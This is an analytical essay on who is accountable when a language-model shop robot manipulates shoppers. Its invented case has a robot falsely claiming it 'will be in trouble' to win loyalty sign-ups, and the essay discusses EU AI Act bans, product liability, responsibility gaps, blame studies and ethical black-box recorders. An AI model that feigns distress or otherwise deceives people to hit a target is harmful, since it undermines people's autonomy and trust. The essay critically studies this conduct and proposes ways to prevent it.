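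### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU AI Act turns part of this view into law by placing duties on "providers" as well as "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) define authority as responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used. A retailer remains the deployer if contractors run the robot on its behalf, and its individual employees are not deployers. Confusingly, the Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the chain.

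When a robot runs another company's language model, each company's role depends on who puts the system together and whose name it carries. A model alone is not an AI system, because it lacks parts such as a user interface. The supplier of a general-purpose model has separate duties, including giving documentation to the companies that build on the model.

| Arrangement | Provider of the AI system | Deployer |
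|---|---|---|
| The maker sells a talking robot under its own brand, using another company's model | Maker | Retailer |
| An integrator combines robot and model and supplies the result under its own name | Integrator | Retailer |
| The retailer commissions the system and puts it into service under the retailer's name | Retailer | Retailer |
| The model supplier sells a complete conversational system, which the retailer runs on a robot | Model supplier | Retailer |

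The law doesn't always put the provider's duties on the party that most shaped the robot's behaviour. A retailer that only enters a sales target on a settings page remains a deployer, and a maker can be the provider even though it may know little about how the model was trained.

### What Article 5 prohibits

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability in Article 5 of the Act have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed other duties but left these two bans unchanged. A company that breaches either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines, the Commission advises reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act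 authoritatively, but national authorities will probably rely on them.

Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so it can apply to both the provider and the retailer, each for its own actions. A case must also meet all of the article's conditions on technique, distorted behaviour and harm.

The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The robot's claim that it "will be in trouble" may well be deceptive, though it is not subliminal, because visitors hear it. The European Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in ways that undermine their autonomy. The plea may also be purposefully manipulative, even though "purposefully" suggests human intent. In the Commission's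 view, a system can manipulate without any human intending it to, for instance because its training data contained many examples of manipulation, or because the people whose feedback trained it approved of manipulative answers.

The provider's best defence would be that the plea was an accident. The guidelines exclude incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. They may also exclude falsehoods that a model generates by mistake, if the provider warned users and built in safeguards. That defence looks weak when a robot repeats the same plea all afternoon and the plea helps meet the target the robot was given.

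The technique must also aim at, or result in, a material distortion of behaviour. This means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A visitor who typed in her email address only because the robot seemed to be in trouble took such a decision, but it is less certain that the plea appreciably impaired her ability to decide. She knew what she was joining and could have walked on, as others did, but she had a false idea of why it mattered. The European Commission, drawing on consumer law, asks whether the technique is likely to have this effect on an average member of the group concerned, so nobody has to prove that behaviour actually changed. If the manipulation is tailored to individuals, authorities can consider the particular person instead.

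### The harm threshold

The loyalty scheme almost certainly does not meet the last condition, that the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission takes this to mean serious effects on people's physical or psychological health or their finances. Under its guidelines, the assessment depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone. Here, a visitor spends two minutes and hands over an email address, and can unsubscribe later.

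Repeating the trick on a hundred thousand people probably would not change the result. Scale is a factor under the guidelines, but the effects on individuals should still be "material and significant in each case". The FTC, by contrast, can treat a small harm to many people as substantial. The guidelines' threshold therefore excludes the manipulation that robots in public places seem most likely to practise, which is brief, does little harm to each person and is repeated with one stranger after another.

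The Commission accepts this and leaves such cases to other laws, especially consumer law, which has no such threshold. That is reasonable when the complaint is about a shop. But consumer law is aimed mainly at the trader, so a supplier whose model produces small manipulations in thousands of shops could escape both sets of rules.

The law would apply more easily to the same plea if a robot used it to sell something expensive. Suppose a robot in a bank lobby got people to sign up for costly credit by claiming that the bank would scrap the robot if they refused. The financial harm could be significant, and the bank and the robot's provider might both be in breach.

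### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It bans systems that exploit that vulnerability and materially distort the person's behaviour, again only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The ban doesn't require a particular technique, or proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to make one.

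If many of the visitors who signed up were children, the first two conditions would seem fairly easy to meet. The European Commission considers children especially likely to form attachments to AI systems, so a robot that pleads with them plausibly exploits their age. Loneliness alone would not qualify a shopper, since anyone can be lonely, but temporary unemployment or heavy debt might.

Harm is again hard to establish. The guidelines recommend a precautionary approach for children, and an effect that is minor for adults may count as significant for children. But obtaining a child's email address still seems much less serious than the Commission's examples, such as a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

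What the provider knew could matter. In discussing biased systems, the Commission treats companies as exploiting people's hardship if they know that a system unlawfully discriminates against those people and is likely to cause them significant harm, but do nothing to correct it. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose own data showed that a robot's pleas worked mainly on children could hardly keep calling that effect accidental.

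The 2026 amendments may offer a better model for small manipulations because they added a ban that doesn't require proof of significant harm. The ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that a provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such images, or if it foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images.

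Lawmakers could divide responsibility in the same way for robots that feign distress to obtain money or personal data. The provider would answer for pleas that the robot reliably produces, and the retailer for those the retailer requested. Feigned distress is far less serious than sexual abuse, so such a rule might fit better in a product standard than in a list of outright bans.

### Reading shoppers' faces

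A robot could also read people's faces to choose the best moment to ask. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or tone of voice, but only in workplaces and educational institutions, and with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Lawmakers limited the ban to these places because employers and schools have power over the people they would watch. The European Commission explains that a supermarket may not use cameras to track its employees' emotions, but that the ban does not cover emotion recognition aimed at customers. The ban would therefore not stop a shop's robot from reading customers' faces.

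The distinction makes sense in terms of power, because a shopper can leave more easily than a cashier who needs the job. But a shopper who doesn't know that the robot is reading her face has no reason to leave. The Commission calls a system manipulative if it secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Yet Article 5(1)(a) doesn't prohibit even this without significant harm.

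Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, so providers must manage the risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also clarified that if a company lawfully places one unit of a type and model on the market before that date, it can keep selling units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. A maker that launches an emotion-reading shop robot before then could sell it for years without meeting these requirements.

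The Act protects tired people even less, because it doesn't count fatigue as an emotion. This allows systems that warn drowsy drivers, but a robot that picked out exhausted parents and approached them would arguably not be using emotion recognition either.

### Product safety and product liability

Product law is well suited to holding makers answerable, because it places the main duties on manufacturers and can require them to fix every unit. But it was written to prevent injuries, and most manipulation doesn't injure anyone.

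The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024. It covers products that consumers use or are directly exposed to when a business serves them, so it can apply to a shop's robot even though no shopper buys it. Manufacturers must analyse the risks in advance, including those from a product's ability to learn, and must investigate complaints and correct or recall dangerous products. Under the regulation, health includes mental health, and lawmakers specifically mentioned the risks that connected products pose to children. A robot that terrified small children could count as unsafe, but one that talked adults into joining a loyalty scheme almost certainly would not.

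The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive in January 2027, is more relevant. A humanoid with motorised arms counts as a machine under it, and its designers will have to address the psychological stress that interacting with it may cause, even where people only share a space with it. Some machines must also respond to people appropriately through words, gestures and facial expressions, and communicate what they are about to do and why. But this requirement protects the people who run or maintain the machine, so it may not help a passer-by.

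The 2026 amendments leave AI in machinery largely to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements that match the AI Act's high-risk rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the regulation, although its essential health and safety requirements still apply. The new requirements may well not cover persuasion, because they are aimed mainly at AI with a safety function. The European Parliament and Council explain that this category excludes systems meant only for user assistance or convenience.

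The amendments may also weaken Article 5's bans on manipulation. The amended Act lists the only articles that apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 5 is not among them. If a single AI system both prevented collisions and chose the robot's words, its maker might argue from August 2028 that the bans did not cover it. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this result, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid it.

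Directive 2024/2853 requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, without proof of fault. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured person can claim against the robot's maker, the supplier of a defective model that the maker built into it, and an integrator that substantially modified the robot. Makers also remain liable for defects introduced by their later updates, and courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. An operator that only uses the robot is not normally liable under this directive.

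The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, as well as physical injury, damage to property and loss of data. A person with dementia could in principle claim if a robot frightened them so badly that they needed treatment. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a shopper who bought a pan they didn't want could not claim. Nor does it cover a loss of privacy on its own. The visitors in the loyalty scheme case therefore could not claim under it, even though it is the law that most directly holds makers and software suppliers responsible.

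### One instruction can change a neutral robot

Makers and suppliers have a good reply to the argument that they fix a robot's behaviour in advance. A company can sell a neutral robot that an operator then makes manipulative with a single instruction, such as "tell people you will be scrapped if they say no". The operator does not need to change the face, the voice or the underlying model. Language models are useful in robots largely because they follow instructions, and a supplier cannot foresee every script its customers will write.

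Suppliers could train their models never to feign distress, but this would also prevent robots from playing a frightened character in a museum play or a patient in a nursing course. A robot might say the same words in all these settings, and the operator knows the setting best. Suppliers can correct a fault overnight in a model that runs on their own servers, but they cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

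The AI Act partly supports this reply. A deployer that uses a system in a prohibited way breaches the Act even if the provider's terms forbade that use and the provider could not have foreseen it. Providers must still take feasible precautions against foreseeable misuse, exclude prohibited uses in their terms and act when they learn of abuse, but the European Commission doesn't expect them to monitor everything their customers do.

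The reply fits the loyalty scheme badly, however, because the retailer asked only for more sign-ups and the manipulative plea came from the model. Responsibility could sensibly depend on whether an ordinary commercial instruction is enough to produce the behaviour. If "get more sign-ups" reliably leads a robot to make people feel guilty, the software is at fault and its supplier should answer for it. If the robot manipulates people only after the operator has asked it to or has removed a safeguard, the operator should bear most of the responsibility. Suppliers could check this before release by giving a robot a range of routine sales targets and recording what it says to people who refuse.

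Such a test would have to use the finished robot, because the same sentence may have little effect on a screen but much more when a small robot with large eyes says it. The model supplier may never have seen the robot's face, and the maker may never have read the integrator's instructions.

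## The case that blame cannot be fixed on one party

When each company knows only part of what a robot will do, it may be unfair to blame any of them for the result. In the loyalty scheme case, the retailer knew where the robot stood and what it was for, but not how the language model would pursue the sign-up target. The model supplier knew a good deal about the model but nothing about the walkway. People who defend this view can still think that the robot manipulated visitors and that someone should stop it, but they argue that nobody had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame.

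### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument for this view, from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.

Ordinary machines fit this principle. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. If the machine does something outside its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

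Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for learning machines. Nobody can inspect a neural network and see what it has learned, so its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour also changes after it leaves the factory, and learning by trial and error makes some errors unavoidable. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not predict or control. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, so it faces a "responsibility gap".

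He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, so his conclusion sounds broader than his argument supports. In a footnote about elevators that learn, he concedes that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling them without properly warning of the dangers.

### A sentence nobody wrote

Each of Matthias's premises is weaker for a talking robot in a shop than for his own examples, although the robot's statement that it "will be in trouble" seems to fit his argument well, since no employee wrote or approved it.

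Matthias says that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or knows more than they do, such as the system that runs sixteen elevators in an office tower. A shop robot talks at the speed of conversation, so staff can follow what it says, but constant supervision might cost as much as the robot saves. Matthias also counts economic obstacles to supervision, but a retailer that chooses not to listen in order to save money can reasonably be asked to defend that choice.

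Nobody could have predicted the exact words, but the companies could have foreseen appeals to pity. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because they do not guarantee that a machine will work correctly on a given occasion. But a rate is very useful when small manipulations are repeated on thousands of strangers. A supplier that knows its model pleads after one refusal in fifty can be sure that many shoppers will hear the plea, even though it can't predict which ones.

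The premise about learning also applies only in part. Most commercial language models do not retrain themselves after each conversation, so tests before release remain informative until the supplier updates the model or someone changes its instructions. The gap would be wider for a robot that kept adjusting what it said to get more sign-ups. It could start pleading in the shop because pleading works, even if it had never pleaded in a test. The companies might not have foreseen this, but they could stay unaware of it for long only if they neglected to check what the robot was saying.

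I think what survives is a narrower claim, mainly about individuals.

The employee who typed the sign-up target into the model's instructions and the engineer who tuned the voice to sound friendly were both doing routine jobs. Neither seems to deserve much blame for a plea that resulted from their combined work.

### Accountability dispersal

Tóth, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *The Dawn of the AI Robots*, describe a different problem, in which there are too many accountable parties. They define accountability dispersal as the extent to which accountability spreads across actors and levels, from designers and users up to governments and international bodies. In their framework, dispersal grows as ethical choices move from people to the machine and as "moral intensity" increases. Moral intensity depends on how many people a failure could affect, how vulnerable they are and how severe the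 effects would be.

They describe four clusters of accountable parties, each containing the one before, like Russian dolls:

- Professional norms among designers are the main check on simple devices such as smart heating.
- The business that uses the robot becomes central for machines such as agricultural and inspection robots.
- Regulators, industry bodies and other institutions join in for uses such as managing health data.
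- International rules are needed for military robots and some care robots.

A sales robot is hard to place in this scheme because the clusters are based on the assumption that machine autonomy and moral intensity rise together. The robot in the walkway has wide freedom over its words, but the stakes for each visitor are tiny. It may therefore involve as many parties as a care robot without attracting the regulators who would make them coordinate. The framework is conceptual, and Tóth and colleagues do not measure how often dispersal lets anyone escape accountability. Still, the framework separates dispersed accountability from a true responsibility gap, in which there would be nobody to ask. People easily confuse the two. When accountability is dispersed, several parties owe an explanation and each can delay by pointing to the others, so there needs to be a rule about who must answer first.

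### The moral crumple zone

People often blame whoever was closest to an automated system, even if that person had only limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that here a human takes the impact, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made mistakes, including shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Early news coverage still focused on human error. Elish sees the same pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's automatic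 braking was disabled, yet attention soon turned to the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

Operators sometimes escape blame, as the technicians largely did when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. They could not see the malfunction, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about the accidents. Elish therefore expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after highly publicised events, and where they could see that something was wrong.

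Manipulation by a shop robot will rarely make headlines, but it could still create a crumple zone inside a company. The person most likely to take the blame is a sales assistant whose manager told her to "keep an eye on" the robot while serving customers. She could hear the robot's plea, but she could not change the model and may have had no authority to switch the robot off. A remote controller reading from a script is similarly exposed. Elish also suggests that other drivers may have taken the blame for collisions that Google's self-driving cars helped to cause by driving unexpectedly. People could likewise blame the visitor, arguing that any sensible adult knows a robot cannot get into trouble.

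This is a good argument against looking for one guilty individual. It is a much weaker argument for excusing the companies, since Elish's complaint is that blaming the nearest person hides the designers and managers who had more control.

### Answering for what nobody predicted

An organisation can accept responsibility for a machine without being able to predict what it will do. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability for its cars when they drove themselves, although it could not have known what every car would do. Matthias thinks that an operator who switches a machine on accepts responsibility for it only because the manual describes what to expect. But dog owners and employers take on open-ended risks, and a retailer could likewise promise to answer for whatever its robot says. However, such promises are voluntary, a company can word them narrowly, and a passer-by may be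 unable to enforce them.

The law can remove the choice by imposing strict liability, which requires no fault. Strict product liability already works this way for injuries, and employers often have to pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work, however carefully the employer chose and trained them. These rules show that someone can be held legally liable even when no one can be blamed. The visitors in the walkway would gain more from the operator's duty to stop the robot and explain its conduct.

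A more direct reply is that somebody did do something wrong, but at an earlier point. People blame a drunk driver for a crash he could no longer avoid, because he chose to drink and then drive. The retailer likewise chose to give the goal "raise sign-ups" to a machine that improvises. The goal itself is innocent, and shops set such targets for staff every day. But human staff usually have some sense of decency, and a company cannot assume that a model will stay within the same limits. The retailer seems blameworthy for setting the goal without limits and then not checking how the robot pursued it.

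How much blame the retailer deserves depends on what it could have known at the time. People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a fair judge would ask what a careful retailer would have known before the robot started work. The retailer's fault is also carelessness, which is less serious than deciding to lie to shoppers. The integrator may share that fault because it turned the target into instructions. This reply therefore justifies some blame, though two or three companies may share it.

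### Robots as legal persons

Another proposal would fill the gap by holding the robot itself responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never proposed such a status.

Legal personhood for robots is attractive because a visitor would have a single defendant. Companies have no feelings either, yet as legal persons they own property and pay damages. A robot with its own fund could in principle do the same.

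Critics reply that the robot's owner would decide how much money it had, unless the law set a minimum, and could then let the robot take the loss. Compulsory insurance held by the operator would provide the same money without shielding the owner from the loss. A company also has directors who can explain a decision and change the policy, whereas a regulator who questioned the robot would get more sentences from the model that produced the plea. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a 1979 IBM slide stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision.

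### Robots that apologise

A robot can draw blame away from its owner by apologising, even without any change in the law. Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, notes that people who apologise normally admit that they did the act, that it was wrong and that they are responsible. Today's robots cannot be responsible, so their apologies may lead listeners to blame the machine and overlook the people behind it. When users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce hate speech in 2016, Microsoft itself apologised, and Kureha thinks this was right because the company had not tested the system adequately.

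Kureha considers some robot apologies acceptable. The android Erica, for example, says sorry when it fails to hear someone, an apology that hides no serious wrongdoing. Human apologies are often inaccurate about responsibility too, and some agencies supply people who apologise on behalf of clients. Kureha argues that the acceptability of a robot apology depends on how badly the people behind the robot have behaved and how far listeners really believe that the robot is to blame.

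Suppose the robot in the walkway told visitors that it was sorry for pressuring them. The apology would hide the retailer's failure to check the robot. Although the harm to each visitor is small, that failure is more serious than the misheard word in Erica's case because it affected everyone who passed. The apology might also help the retailer's business. Kureha cites several experiments in which robot apologies restored trust, and *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) reports that people preferred robots that blamed themselves for mistakes to robots that blamed the person or the team.

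An apology from the robot could not fulfil the retailer's duties. It commits nobody to correcting the fault, and Kureha argues that even an automatic error report to the developers would not solve this, because the person hearing the apology cannot tell whether the developers act on the report. An apology from the retailer would at least come from a party that can keep a promise, but the retailer would still have to stop the pleas, answer a regulator's questions and delete the email addresses of visitors who wanted them deleted.

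### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that many people blame machines. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 students each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The robot then wrongly scored their performance in a game and denied them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree, less than they would a human but more than they would a vending machine. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). Time magazine reported that people in another room were controlling the robot, so the students were blaming a machine for what humans had made it do.

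*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero and colleagues, 2024) examined how 498 people recruited online judged Danaher's three kinds of deception. Each read one short story, rated the robot's behaviour and said whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

| Kind of deception | Story | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Named no other deceiver |
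|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | A housekeeping robot secretly records people in a rented home | −74.6 | 78.3 | 19.9% |
| Superficial state | A robot in a home goods store says it is in pain while moving a heavy object | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75.3% |
| External state | A care robot lies to a woman about her dead husband | +22.7 | 62.4 | 78.6% |

In the recording story, 111 participants named the owner or manager of the property as deceptive, and 16 named the programmer or creator. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people saw this robot as a "vessel" for someone else's deception. In the story about pain, which is closest to the loyalty scheme, only 21 people named the programmer or creator and four named the store's manager or employer. Many participants who pointed out that the robot was programmed still named no one else as deceptive. If shoppers reacted the same way, they would direct little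 anger at the shop over a robot's plea.

No direct replication of the Robovie experiment seems to have appeared since the start of 2025. The nearest new evidence concerns generative AI without a robot body. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors could first divide fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI.

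This supports Elish's worry that people near the machine absorb blame that belongs elsewhere. Where blame falls also affects compensation, because in some American states a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then recover the full amount from any one of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves. Such a rule would suit a robot that involves several companies, at least where someone has suffered a loss.

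Written stories have limits as evidence about robots in public. Readers of the recording story knew about the recording, which a real guest might never discover, and they had no robot in front of them to feel sorry for. Rosero and colleagues used only one story for each kind of deception, so the approval for the care robot may reflect the kind motive in that story more than any tolerance of lies about the outside world. They also asked who else was deceptive, not who should explain, pay or put things right. The Robovie study avoided some of these problems by using a real encounter, but it included only 40 students.

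Better experiments would still not settle who ought to be held accountable. Stedtler and Leventi argue that everyday blame reflects power and stereotypes as well as wrongdoing, and they cite a study in which men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments in which people blamed an AI more if they thought its mind was humanlike, an impression the researchers sometimes created by giving it a name, an age and hobbies. The company involved then received less blame if participants had to divide a fixed amount between the parties, but no less if they rated each party separately, so the result also depended on how the question was asked. If public blame decided who was held accountable, a company could reduce its own share by making its robot seem more humanlike.

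## The case for built-in identifiers, recorders and incident investigation

Before anyone can decide whether the retailer, the maker or nobody is to blame for the plea in the walkway, someone has to show that the robot made it. Suppose a visitor complains a week after signing up. She remembers a white robot near the escalators that said it would be in trouble. The retailer replies, correctly, that the line isn't in the robot's script, because the language model generated it. The leasing firm has since replaced the robot, and the supplier has updated the model. A consumer authority could test the new robot a hundred times without hearing the plea. Even the old model might not repeat it, since a language model's output is usually partly random.

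Supporters of these measures argue that rules about who is accountable achieve little unless someone can link an incident to a particular robot and reconstruct what it did. They would therefore give every robot a visible identifier and a recorder, and have trained people investigate incidents.

Good records would also help the companies work out which of them was responsible. A retailer could show that the pleas began the morning after a software update, and a supplier could show that the retailer had removed a safeguard. In *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, a report on identity codes for Chinese humanoids, Zhou (2026) quotes the standards official Xie Shaofeng on accidents. Xie says that without trustworthy real-time data, it is hard to tell whether a user mishandled the robot or the product was defective.

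Identifiers are the cheaper part of the proposal. EU product safety rules already require consumer products to carry a type, batch or serial number and the manufacturer's name and address. But a batch may contain thousands of units, and a visitor can't learn from the manufacturer's address who was running the robot at the time. A short number on the robot's chest, linked to a public register of operators, would let the visitor find out. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) call for clear labels with the make, the model and the manufacturer's contact details, because in many settings the manufacturer is the only party anyone could call.

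### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Lab and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford argued in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The name reflects their opinion that it would be unethical not to have one. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft open standard, which anyone may read and implement free of charge. The draft is version 0.1 and is open for comment. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) groups it with the openly published documents behind most internet protocols, and so outside the formal standards bodies.

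The black box can be software inside the robot's controller or a separate program connected over a network. It records what the robot senses, what its motors do and what it decides, ideally with the reasons for its decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour.

A log has three kinds of record. One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. One "data data" record gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, each with a date, a time and what the robot was sensing or doing. By default, the robot logs its movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds. It might save a camera image every ten seconds, and it logs commands and replies whenever they occur.

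When the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest one. This works well for investigating a collision, where the last few minutes matter most, but poorly for investigating manipulation. At the rates just given, a robot writes about 2,160 routine records an hour, nearly all of them wheel positions, sensor readings and pictures. The recorder would erase a sentence spoken to a visitor along with the wheel readings from the same moment, but an investigator of the loyalty scheme would want months of sentences and hardly any wheel readings.

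Storage costs don't justify losing the robot's sentences. At the image size in the draft's example, a month of recording ten hours a day would take up roughly 33 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The text of the robot's speech would add very little.

The draft has no rule on who may read the log. Winfield and colleagues expect designers, operators and accident investigators to use it, and suggest it could help a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" They admit this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own recorder. But nobody outside the companies gets a right to a copy, so in practice whoever holds the robot would decide who sees the log.

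The protection against tampering is also weak. Under the draft, each record ends with a non-cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from the contents that no longer matches if they change. This catches accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

### A sample log for the loyalty scheme

The table shows what the recorder might hold for one encounter in the invented case, using the draft's field labels. It combines entries from the meta data record and a single robot data record.

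| Field | Status in the draft | Entry | Does it reveal the sign-up goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| botN, botM (robot name, manufacturer) | Required | Greeter; the maker's name | No |
| resP (responsible person) | Required | Store manager, phone number | No, but investigators learn whom to ask |
| botS, opeR (serial number, operator) | Optional | 000417; the retailer | No |
| ebbD, ebbT (date, time) | Required | 2026:10:10; 15:12:08:000 | No |
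| actV (actuator position) | Optional | 003:-0021.50, the head lowered | No |
| camF (camera image) | Optional | Still picture of a visitor | No |
| txtR (text reply) | Optional | "I will be in trouble unless you sign up" | Only by inference |
| decC (decision code and reason) | Optional | 0031:visitor refused, ask again | Partly |
| sysX (free field) | Optional | 01:goal=raise sign-ups | Yes |

A log with only the fields the draft requires would show little more than that a robot called Greeter was switched on at 3:12. The plea would appear only if the company had chosen to record speech. Even then, investigators could infer the robot's goal only from a pattern, such as hundreds of replies that return to the loyalty scheme after a refusal, and the pattern would not show who had set the goal.

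The field for decisions and reasons is less useful when a language model chooses what the robot says. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and gives the reason "obstacle detected", which is informative because a rule in the controller links the obstacle to the turn. A language model has no comparable rule for choosing a sentence. If the integrator fills the field by prompting the model for an explanation, investigators get more generated text, which may not reflect what produced the plea.

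The draft has no dedicated field for the operator's goal. A maker could record the goal in the free field, but may have a reason to hide it. The maker may also not know the goal, because it is in the integrator's instructions, perhaps on a server that the robot's recorder cannot access.

One remedy would be to log the model's version and a cryptographic fingerprint of its instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. The fingerprint would not disclose the instructions to competitors, but an investigator could later demand the full text from the integrator and use the fingerprint to check whether that text was in force at 15:12. The integrator would also have to keep a history of edits to show who changed the instructions and when.

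The log would need another field to capture dark patterns on the robot's screen. The draft covers the text a robot displays but not its layout, so the log would not show that "yes" was far more prominent than "no". In their earlier paper on investigations, Winfield and colleagues expected a recorder for the Pepper robot to capture what its touch screen displayed.

EU law will not fill these gaps soon. The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require automatic event logging, and deployers will have to keep the logs for at least six months. But a sales robot that doesn't try to read emotions probably won't count as high-risk.

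### How an investigation would work

Aviation investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Winfield and colleagues propose the same approach for social robots. Investigators would first gather information, then analyse the facts, draw conclusions and, if necessary, make sure someone puts remedies in place.

The analysis uses an existing method called why-because analysis. Investigators draw a graph that runs from the accident back to its causes, including things that should have happened but didn't. They test each link by asking whether the effect would still have occurred without the supposed cause.

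Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. Its log shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub of her smart home, and that it asked aloud for help with the connection, a request Rose probably didn't understand. No witness had mentioned either fact. But the investigators could not tell from the log why the robot's own sensors were producing faulty data. They worked that out from an interview with the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot with disinfectant every week on the retirement complex's instructions. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and recommend a backup connection, among other changes.

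For the loyalty scheme, the graph would start from the visitors who gave their email addresses after hearing a false plea. The causes would include the instruction to raise sign-ups, the lack of any limit on how, and the fact that nobody listened. The link between the plea and the sign-up is the weakest, because nobody can know whether a particular visitor would have joined anyway. But with a log of several thousand encounters, investigators could compare the sign-up rate before and after the robot began to plead. This would be decent evidence about the practice as a whole, provided nothing else important had changed, such as the crowd or the discount on offer.

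The proposed team would have an independent lead investigator, an independent expert on human-robot interaction and another on robot hardware and software. The other members would be a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. That engineer may know nothing about a talking robot's language model, so the team would also need people from the integrator and the model supplier. Preferably it would also include a psychologist, whom Winfield and colleagues suggest only for some cases.

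Interested parties on the investigation team are easier to accept if its purpose is learning. In aviation, investigators work separately from anyone who assigns blame or liability, and the law restricts the use of their evidence for punishment or lawsuits, so that people speak openly. The same protection would let the sales assistant who had been told to watch the robot admit that she heard the plea and did nothing, without taking the blame in place of her managers.

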